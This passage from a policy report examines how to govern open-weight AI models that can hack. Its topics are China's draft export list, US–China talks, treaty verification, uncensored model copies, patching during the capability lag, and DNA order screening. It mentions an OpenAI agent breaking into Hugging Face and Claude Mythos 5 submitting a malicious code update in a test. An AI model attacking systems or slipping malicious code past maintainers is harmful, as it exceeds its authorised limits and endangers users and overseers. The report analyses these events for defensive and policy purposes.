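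Chinese regulators have started to write more specific rules. Homeland Security News Wire reports that the national standards body is drafting rules on how developers release open models and how others reuse them. In early November an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning ministry, said it was speeding up new safety standards. Chinese AI rules have so far concentrated on what models may say, so the effect of the new standards will depend on what they cover. A standard that only checked a model's answers on political subjects would not address hacking. Requiring developers to test copies of their models with refusals removed would go further than American law does.

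### The draft export list of October 2026

On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Of the 23 that concern AI, the draft would ban the export of six and require a licence for 17, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026). Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists the items, of which these bear most directly on outside models:

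| Proposed treatment | Technology |
|---|---|
| Ban | AI that generates malicious code, changes it to avoid detection, and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems |
| Ban | Models offered as services after training on China's "core data" |
| Licence | AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities, above set benchmarks |
| Licence | Weights, source code and architecture of the largest or most capable models |

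A model falls into the last row if it meets any of three conditions: at least 10²⁶ operations in training, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten for certain abilities. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates by Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the limit, so no Chinese model yet meets the compute condition. Four exceed the size limit: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. No model from DeepSeek or Z.ai does, although Z.ai plans to give GLM-5.5 about 3 trillion parameters. The top-ten condition could cover their current models, but the draft doesn't specify whose ranking counts.

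The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the size limit as applying only to models trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information whose leak could endanger security or the economy. Both law firms treat training on such data as a separate ground for control. Under the Straits Times' reading, Kimi K3 would need a licence only if Moonshot had used such data.

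### Whether the draft reaches published weights

Whether China's controls can prevent these models from spreading depends on when and how the weights leave the country. The Commerce Ministry set out its position in answers to journalists, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reprinted in *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

- Weights that are already public fall outside the controls, so the draft doesn't affect copies of Kimi K3.
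- A developer that wants to publish a restricted model can get an automatic licence. The ministry says such exports can essentially go ahead as soon as the exporter files.
- Handing the weights privately to a foreign customer, who then runs the model abroad, counts as an export and needs a licence.
- Selling access over the internet does not count, because the customer never receives the weights.

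A Chinese company would therefore find it easier to release a model publicly than to license it to one foreign firm. This arrangement makes sense if the ministry mainly wants to protect Chinese technology from foreign buyers and keep its open-source industry growing, but not as protection against misuse, since public release is what gives criminals access.

The ministry could still use the draft to control publication. It would know of a release before it happened, and it could stop granting the licence automatically. The easier procedure also applies only to restricted technologies, not banned ones. If officials decided that a model was a banned tool for generating malicious code, the developer would have no licence to apply for. But according to Akin, the public-domain exemption covers the banned AI items too. If a developer published such a model unlawfully, the published copy would presumably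 then fall outside the controls.

It is also unclear when a general-purpose model counts as a hacking tool. GLM-5.3 can turn a security fix into a working attack, but it can also write ordinary software. Jincheng Tongda & Neal suggest that the decision may depend partly on whether a system is designed mainly for use against sensitive targets, a test that would exempt most general-purpose models. Developers that can't be sure how officials will interpret the rule have a reason to remove hacking abilities before being asked to.

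The comment period ended on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final list by early December. Since 16 October, exporters have nevertheless had to register before they transfer or license any technology on the draft list. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant to cover open releases.

Registration does not seem to have slowed developers much so far. On 22 October, six days after the rule took effect, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed both open releases and overseas licensing (*China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control*, 2026). ChinaTalk adds that developers have an incentive to publish their largest models before the final list appears, because weights that are public by then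 will be exempt.

### Models with reduced hacking ability

By mid-November several Chinese developers had become more cautious. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg that Alibaba had launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it that month, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. In August, Z.ai had reviewed GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before publishing the weights.

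Bloomberg links these decisions to the draft export ban, but the timing doesn't prove the draft caused them. A company that keeps its weights private can charge everyone who uses the model, so Alibaba would have had a commercial reason too. Tencent's chief scientist, Yao Shunyu, gave a safety reason at an event in Hong Kong, saying that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm.

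The Bloomberg report doesn't mention any outside test of the reductions. Starting one would be fairly simple for Kimi K3.1 Pro, because anyone can download the weights. An institute could run the model on ExploitBench, where Kimi K3 scored 32 percent. A lower score would be good evidence of a reduction, but an equal score would be harder to interpret. A better general model would normally also be better at hacking, so an equal score could still reflect a reduction, and only Moonshot could check by testing a version without it.

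The institute would then have to fine-tune the model on examples of exploit writing and record how much training it took to restore the ability. Earlier research gives little reason for confidence that the model would withstand this test, because fine-tuning defeats most safeguards in the weights and hacking knowledge overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing hacking material from the training data is cheap and effective but can't eliminate the risk.

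Even a lasting reduction in hacking ability would apply only to new models. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 remain available with whatever hacking ability they had in the summer, and attackers can keep using them. The reductions could stop open models from getting much better at hacking, which would give defenders time to catch up with those already published. Developers would have to repeat them in every release, though, and one competitor that left the ability in would end the benefit.

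### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, writing in The Wire China, cite American media reports that the agenda included the misuse of open-source tools by people outside government. Neither side confirmed this.

Chinese and US officials discussed AI alongside trade in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Days later the two countries' presidents agreed to hold talks that the US calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The dialogue was to meet by November. The presidents also agreed on a channel for urgent warnings about AI incidents.

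On the eve of the next meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange good practice for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports the same aim. This is the closest the public record comes to open weights. It is also awkward for Washington, which exempted open-weight models, including Chinese ones, from its own testing programme in August.

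The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation", according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Officials still had to settle the details of the incident channel. Bessent announced the next day that both leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement.

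Trump afterwards spoke of "joint guardrails" and moderate safety rules, as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*, but neither government has published any. Bessent also said that all AI-based attacks came from Chinese models, which is wrong, since an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face that summer. He added that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. His remarks suggest that the American side sees its lead as the main protection. If so, it will be reluctant to accept limits that also apply to American companies.

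### Open weights as a first subject

Loke and Casper propose that agreements between the United States and China begin with open-weight models. Agreements between rivals usually fail over verification, because neither side wants to show the other its most valuable systems. With a published model, American and Chinese testers can download the same file, run the same tests and compare results without trusting each other. Both governments also support open models and would suffer if a serious incident turned the public against such models. Loke and Casper suggest starting with a technical working group that could later develop common standards and, eventually, limits on dangerous abilities.

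The proposal is realistic about trust, but the advantage it relies on begins only when the weights are public. By then, the two sides can't withdraw the model even if they agree on how dangerous it is. Testing before release requires access to weights that the developer has not yet shared.

A partial solution is for the developer's own government to test the model before release and give the other side the results along with a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the weights. Changing even one weight would change the hash. Once the developer publishes the model, the other side can recalculate the hash to confirm that it has the version that was tested, then repeat the tests. It would discover any false results within weeks. A government could still deceive the other side once, but would find it much harder to get away with doing so again.

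An agreement limited to open weights would also restrict China more than the United States. The leading American models are mostly closed, so their developers would give up little, while Chinese companies rely on publishing their models to win users abroad. Loke and Casper warn that either side may be tempted to use safety standards against the other in the technology race. Beijing would have reason to suspect this if Washington proposed strict rules for published models and none for closed American ones. Beijing might ask for something in return, such as more access to chips.

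### What a binding agreement would need

Any agreement needs a common definition of the models it covers. The American, European and Chinese rules already contain several definitions, and the same model can meet some of them but not others.

| Threshold | Where it appears | Does it cover Kimi K3? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | EU AI Act | Probably | Misses later models that need less compute |
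| 10²⁶ operations | Chinese draft, Hawley and Blumenthal bill | Probably not | Has missed every Chinese model so far |
| 2 trillion parameters | Chinese draft | Yes | Developers can build a slightly smaller model |
| Global top ten | Chinese draft | Probably, at release | A dangerous model drops out when ten better ones exist |
| Score on a test of dangerous ability | None of these | Depends on the limit | Depends on how hard testers try |

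A limit on dangerous ability fits the purpose best but would cause the most disputes. If the two governments banned the publication of any model that matches Mythos Preview's 57.2 percent on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 would be allowed, because it scored 54.4 percent by Z.ai's own measurement. A different prompt could raise its score to the limit, so the agreement would also have to specify the prompts, tools, budget and amount of fine-tuning.

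Each side must also be able to learn whether the other is complying. Publication of a model is easy to detect because anyone can download the file, including the other government. Secret training is much harder to detect. Inspectors would have to know where the chips are and what they are being used for, and the hardware that could record this is not ready. Intelligence agencies can look for large data centres and unusual power use, but a state could train a forbidden model in a data centre that it had declared for another purpose.

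The two sides could avoid much of this problem with a narrower agreement that restricts only publication. It would require no inspections of data centres, but each government could keep training more powerful models in private. Such an agreement would protect the public from criminals with downloaded models, but not from a hostile state.

The last requirement is a penalty that makes cheating unattractive. Suppose a government gains G if it cheats unnoticed and loses L if the other side catches it, and the chance of being caught is p. Cheating does not pay if

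p × L > (1 − p) × G, or p > G ÷ (G + L).

A penalty of three times the gain deters a government only if the chance of detection exceeds 25 percent, and a penalty of half the gain only if that chance exceeds 67 percent. Publication is almost certain to be detected, so even a modest penalty would deter a government that expects to face it. Secret training may have a low chance of detection, in which case the penalty has to be severe.

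The obvious penalties are export bans on chips or, from China, on rare earths. Both governments already use these in trade disputes, so each might suspect that an accusation of cheating was really about trade. The agreement would also have to deal with leaks. If an employee posted the weights of a forbidden model, the government could deny responsibility, and it might be impossible to prove otherwise. If the agreement also required governments to guard the weights to an agreed standard, the other side could at least check whether that standard was met.

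### A draft treaty with a different aim

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to halt the race towards superhuman AI, published a detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Owners would have to place any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. At a training speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the upper limit, so an unmonitored group could hardly exceed it.

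The draft addresses all three requirements with a clear threshold, a plan for inspecting chips, and penalties that can escalate from sanctions to disabling data centres. It would even affect people who hold the largest published models. Sixteen standard H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, too little for Kimi K3's 1,400 gigabytes of weights, so most private servers able to run the model at a useful speed would have to be monitored.

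However, the draft is far too restrictive to guide an agreement on open weights. Training Kimi K3 and the leading American models probably took at least ten times the permitted compute in each case. China and the United States would have to stop training similar models, although Trump had just told the Shenzhen summit that he would not allow rules that stifle the technology. The training limits would also do little to prevent small alterations. Removing the refusals from a published model takes perhaps 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a hundredth of the amount at which monitoring would begin.

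### Nuclear and encryption controls

Supporters of a treaty often point to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. It has not stopped every state from building a bomb, but far fewer have done so than governments feared in the 1960s. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps accounts of nuclear material and treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a weapon. If that much disappears from a declared store, inspectors have a good chance of noticing.

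The nuclear comparison works for chips, which are also scarce, physical and made by few suppliers, but not for model weights. Copying a model leaves the original unchanged, so an inventory can never reveal the theft as it could with plutonium. A developer can also publish a model and still have it, whereas a state that gives away plutonium has less for itself. Peaceful reactors and weapons mostly use material of different grades, which inspectors can measure, but the same weights can be used to repair software or attack it.

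Nuclear history also shows that agreements can be hard to enforce. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The UN Security Council responded with sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons. If the United States or China broke an AI agreement, the Council could do even less, because both can veto its decisions.

Encryption software resembles weights more closely, since both are files that anyone can copy. The United States treated strong encryption as a military export, but after Phil Zimmermann released his encryption program PGP in 1991, copies spread abroad. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned PGP's source code from printed books, which American law allowed anyone to export. The US government relaxed most of its encryption controls in 2000. About 40 states, not including China, coordinate export controls under the Wassenaar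 Arrangement, which exempts software in the public domain.

This history is a fair guide to what happens after publication, but governments have a better chance of preventing the publication of a frontier model than they had with PGP. A single programmer could write PGP on a home computer, so governments could not have controlled everyone able to produce an equivalent. Only a few companies can train a model like Kimi K3, and their governments know who they are. The consequences of failure may also differ. Strong encryption mainly protects the people who use it, and online banking and shopping came to depend on it. A published model that could help someone spread a disease would not give most people comparable protection, so governments have more reason to prevent its release.

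## Limiting harm once a model is already available

Once a developer publishes a model or a thief leaks it, people keep the copies they download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the wide spread of open-weight models inevitable and calls building resilience to their risks critical. Governments and companies can still act in five places.

| Where to act | Possible action | Whom it stops | Way around it |
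|---|---|---|---|
| Download sites | Delete the model's page or restrict access | People who give up after one search | Another site or a private copy |
| Hosting companies | Filter requests, suspend accounts | People without a suitable server | A host without filters |
| Rented chips | Verify customers, look for signs of misuse | People who can't hide their identity | Front companies, foreign providers, own hardware |
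| Altered copies | Identify and test them, alert sites and hosts | Nobody directly | Keeping the copy private |
| Targets of misuse | Repair software, screen orders for synthetic DNA | Any attacker who needs that weakness or that order | An unrepaired system or a seller that doesn't screen |

Measures in the first four places mainly hinder casual users, who have an ordinary computer and a credit card and are unlikely to persist for long. They do less to hinder a well-equipped group, which has its own server and a saved copy of the weights. Casual users need a host to run a model as large as Kimi K3, but they can run a much smaller one at home without anyone noticing.

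### Download sites and altered copies

A site such as Hugging Face can delete a model, limit it to approved accounts or put a warning on its page. Hugging Face has left most altered models alone. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) searched more than 700,000 language models on the site and found 11,598 "uncensored" ones. Only 16.5 percent of these carried a warning label under Hugging Face's content policy. The uncensored models averaged 15,461 downloads each, so deleting one would usually leave many copies in private hands.

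Copies also remain on the site itself. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the company 10a Labs counted 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face and found that people had repackaged each one 2.4 times on average, adding about 8,300 versions. If a model has three versions and a moderator has a 90 percent chance of finding each, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent, and anyone can upload that version again.

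A site that hosts models can track altered copies by comparing their weights. A hash matches only exact duplicates, but fine-tuning usually changes the weights very little, so a program that measures their similarity can often link an altered model to its original. The site can compare only files it can read, so this method misses versions that are never uploaded and programs that send requests to an altered model on a private server.

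A regulator can still track which altered models people use and what they use them for. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use uncensored models, and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. Forty-three percent mentioned Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, while 14 percent pointed to direct downloads from Hugging Face. A regulator that dealt only with Hugging Face would therefore miss much of the distribution. Institutes could also use a list of the altered models in use to choose which ones to test, instead of testing only the developer's original.

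Removing copies of a model helps most in the first hours after a leak. Later, it may deter someone acting on impulse, but for small models it has not deterred many people. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

### Hosts and cloud providers

A company that hosts an open-weight model receives every request, so it can filter and log requests and suspend accounts, much as a closed developer can. It can also decline to offer versions of the model without refusals. But a customer it suspends can buy access to identical weights from a competitor, which a closed developer's customer can't do. A single careless host therefore lets anyone who finds it avoid the restrictions of all the others.

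Customers who rent chips directly have more privacy because the cloud provider normally doesn't see which model they run or what they ask it. The provider can still check identity documents, payment details and network traffic, and act on complaints from victims. These checks stop people who use their own name or a clumsy false one, but a state agency can avoid them by renting through a front company or buying the server.

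Rules designed for large training runs don't help limit misuse of a model that is already available, because misuse takes so few chips. Kimi K3 fits on a server with eight of Nvidia's B300s. At an assumed $5 per chip per hour, renting the server costs $40 an hour, or about $29,000 a month. The American rental rule of November 2026 covers only customers from certain countries, and starts at roughly 330 advanced chips, about 40 times as many as that server has. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of all foreign customers, but it had not finalised that rule when President Biden left office a year later. A rule strict enough to cover eight chips would also apply to many start-ups and university laboratories.

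Customer checks may be more useful after an attack than before it. If investigators trace an intrusion to a rented server, verified customer records can show who paid for the server. The provider can also shut it down, which forces the attacker to find another machine, although the attacker still has the weights.

### Repairing software before outside models arrive

The measures that work against well-equipped groups are those that protect their targets. During the capability lag, before outsiders have an equally capable model, defenders can use a closed one to find and fix flaws.

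Suppose an organisation knows of 1,000 serious flaws in its systems when the closed model appears, and repairs 15 percent of the remainder each month. After m months the share still open is

0.85^m.

About 38 percent of the flaws remain when outside models arrive after a six-month lag, and about 52 percent after a four-month lag. The scenario is invented, but the repair rate is realistic. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 8*, using repair data from 500 firms, found that the median organisation repaired about 15 percent of its open flaws each month.

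The formula assumes that a fix exists on the first day, but the organisation can't install one until somebody has found the flaw, confirmed it and written the patch. The table shows what happens if this takes three months, and what happens if the organisation repairs twice as fast.

| Lag | 15% a month, fixes ready at once | 15% a month, fixes ready after three months | 30% a month, fixes ready at once |
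|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 52% | 85% | 24% |
| 6 months | 38% | 61% | 12% |
| 9 months | 23% | 38% | 4% |

If the lag drops from six months to four, the organisation would have to raise its repair rate from 15 percent a month to about 22 percent to leave the same number of flaws open. Doubling the rate to 30 percent would leave fewer open than a six-month lag at the old rate.

If the same organisation also discovers 50 new flaws each month, it has about 585 unrepaired after six months instead of 377. At a repair rate of 15 percent a month, the total would never fall below 333, however long the lag.

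Real organisations also don't repair flaws at a constant rate. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) analyses more than a billion repair records for flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. In 2025, 35 percent of cases were still open 28 days after the American government listed the flaw, up from 27 percent a year earlier. That is much faster than 15 percent a month, but these are the most urgent flaws. About 9 percent of cases, perhaps 47 million, stayed open and showed no sign of being repaired. An attacker who can search thousands of networks with little effort will look for these. Abbasi's employer, Qualys, sells software for managing repairs and so has an interest in describing the problem as severe, though it also supplied the data to the telecoms company Verizon for its annual report on breaches.

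Verizon's own figures also show repairs slowing. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that organisations had completely repaired only 26 percent of the known exploited flaws, down from 38 percent, and that the median time to a full repair had risen from 32 days to 43. The data end in October 2025, before the surge in AI-discovered flaws that began the following spring.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

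The largest attempt to use the lag in this way began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing. It gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, so that they could search their own software for flaws first. In early June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, from industries such as power, water and healthcare. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to twelve months.

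Finding flaws has proved easier than fixing them. Within weeks, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, and repairs there were slower. By 22 May it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75.

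The count of 2 November covers flaws of every severity and several Claude models. Anthropic (2026) lists these stages:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12 percent of what Anthropic reported to them. The security company VulnCheck gives a lower count of 217 fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which probably misses some repairs, since VulnCheck also traced 442 published vulnerability records to Anthropic. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, repeats the 217 figure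 and compares it with the thousands of findings. That comparison is harsh, because maintainers can't repair flaws that nobody has reported to them.

VulnCheck also noticed that duplicates in the ledger had risen from two to 1,670 in two months. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that its own models had found twice, so the rise doesn't support VulnCheck's conclusion that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first. VulnCheck's other, stronger criticism concerns the reports that Anthropic sends to maintainers without human review. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 such reports as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor, and had nine left to assess. The 94 percent accuracy that Anthropic reports applies only to findings that outside firms have reviewed.

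Only two of the 442 recorded flaws are known to have been used in real attacks. VulnCheck takes this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. But the number could also be low because defenders fixed the flaws in time, or because attackers had not yet been able to find them, so it isn't enough to tell whether the danger was exaggerated.

In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. That average presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had patched, and most reported flaws have no known patch. Users also remain exposed until they install the patch. If installation takes the 43 days that Verizon measured, patching and installation together take about two months, half of a four-month lag. In the meantime, the published patch can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox.

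The main limit on fixing software flaws is now the number of people who can check vulnerability reports and write patches. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the project's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" in May, because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, went from around nine security messages a month to about 70. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* describes the response, which includes at least five industry projects and Gold Eagle, an American government programme to collect vulnerability reports and speed up repairs.

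IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat assigned 20,000 engineers to one of these projects, Lightwell, which repaired more than 400 flaws in Java software after its launch in June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*. For paying customers, Lightwell also adapts fixes to older versions that companies still run. Many companies would otherwise leave these versions unrepaired because upgrading could break their systems.

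Organisations that can't patch in time have other defences. Anthropic recommends multi-factor login, stricter default settings and detailed logs, which help against flaws nobody has found yet. Human review can also catch malicious code. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* describes a British test in the summer of 2026 in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted a malicious update to a real open-source project, whose owner spotted the code and rejected it.

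### Who gets the head start

Early access helps only those who receive it, at least until their repairs reach everyone else. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will need the best tools, but each additional recipient adds another account that an attacker could steal.

Since August, Anthropic has tried to limit harm by sharing Mythos 5's results but not the model itself. A company can have the model scan its code and receive a list of flaws with suggested patches, but can't ask it to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also announced $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. The credits pay for use of the model. Because it was already finding flaws faster than people could repair them, the value of the credits depends on how much recipients spend on writing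 and testing patches.

In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the British defence institute RUSI objects on different grounds, asking who decides which defenders qualify for early access, by what published criteria, and how an excluded organisation can appeal. Each developer now makes these decisions separately. A government can also override them, as happened when the order of 12 June led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5. A European hospital relying on early access would have lost it overnight, while attackers could have kept using models they had already downloaded.

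### When defenders need an open model

Hugging Face had a similar problem in July 2026, when closed models refused to do much of the investigation into the attack by OpenAI's agents. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face needed to reconstruct thousands of actions from a log of more than 17,000 events, and the real attack commands in the log triggered the models' safeguards.

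Hugging Face then analyzed the attack with GLM-5.2, running the model on its own machines so that it didn't have to send the attack data or the stolen credentials outside the company. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The analysis identified which passwords and keys the attackers had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

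This is good evidence that open models can help defenders, although it comes from Hugging Face, whose business is hosting such models. It is weaker evidence that developers should publish ever more capable ones. GLM-5.2 was several months behind the best closed models but was still good enough, because reading a log takes less skill than breaking into a network. Defenders who want to find flaws before an attacker does may need a model as good as the attacker's, as July's open-weights letter argued.

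Developers of closed models can solve part of the problem by vetting defenders in advance. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program already gives approved security teams weaker safeguards on some models. A company that had enrolled before the attack might have been able to use Claude, but it would still have had to send its stolen credentials to an outside provider. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

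### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biological defence relies more on blocking the materials an attacker needs, because human bodies can't be patched like software. Many laboratories order custom DNA from commercial suppliers. Suppliers that screen orders compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If they find a match, they check who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason for the order, and refuse it if they aren't satisfied. Screening works regardless of which AI model, if any, advised the customer.

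Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium agree to screen both orders and customers, and the consortium estimates that they represent about 80 percent of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity. A malicious buyer could succeed more than 20 percent of the time, because buyers choose their suppliers and can try another company after each refusal. A buyer can also use a small machine to make DNA in their own laboratory, which avoids screening unless the manufacturer builds it into the machine.

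Government rules have gaps as well. A 2024 US framework told recipients of federal research money to buy only from suppliers that screen orders, but it did not cover privately funded customers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The UK's October 2024 guidance is voluntary. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025, and Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a US bill in early 2026. A risk assessor should check which of these rules now bind suppliers before giving screening much weight.

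Suppliers that do screen can miss dangerous orders. In a test that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped lightly disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. A 2025 study led by Microsoft researchers found that AI tools could redesign toxins to evade screening software. The software's makers improved it in response, but about 3 percent of the designs most likely to work still got through.

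Screening DNA orders is well suited to the risk from outside models. People with little training gain the most from a model's advice, and they are also the most likely to order openly from a large supplier and to have no convincing explanation for the order. Screening would not stop a state laboratory, which can make its own DNA. To cover more of the people between these extremes, a government would have to make screening mandatory for every supplier, test suppliers with disguised orders, and let them warn one another about customers they have refused.
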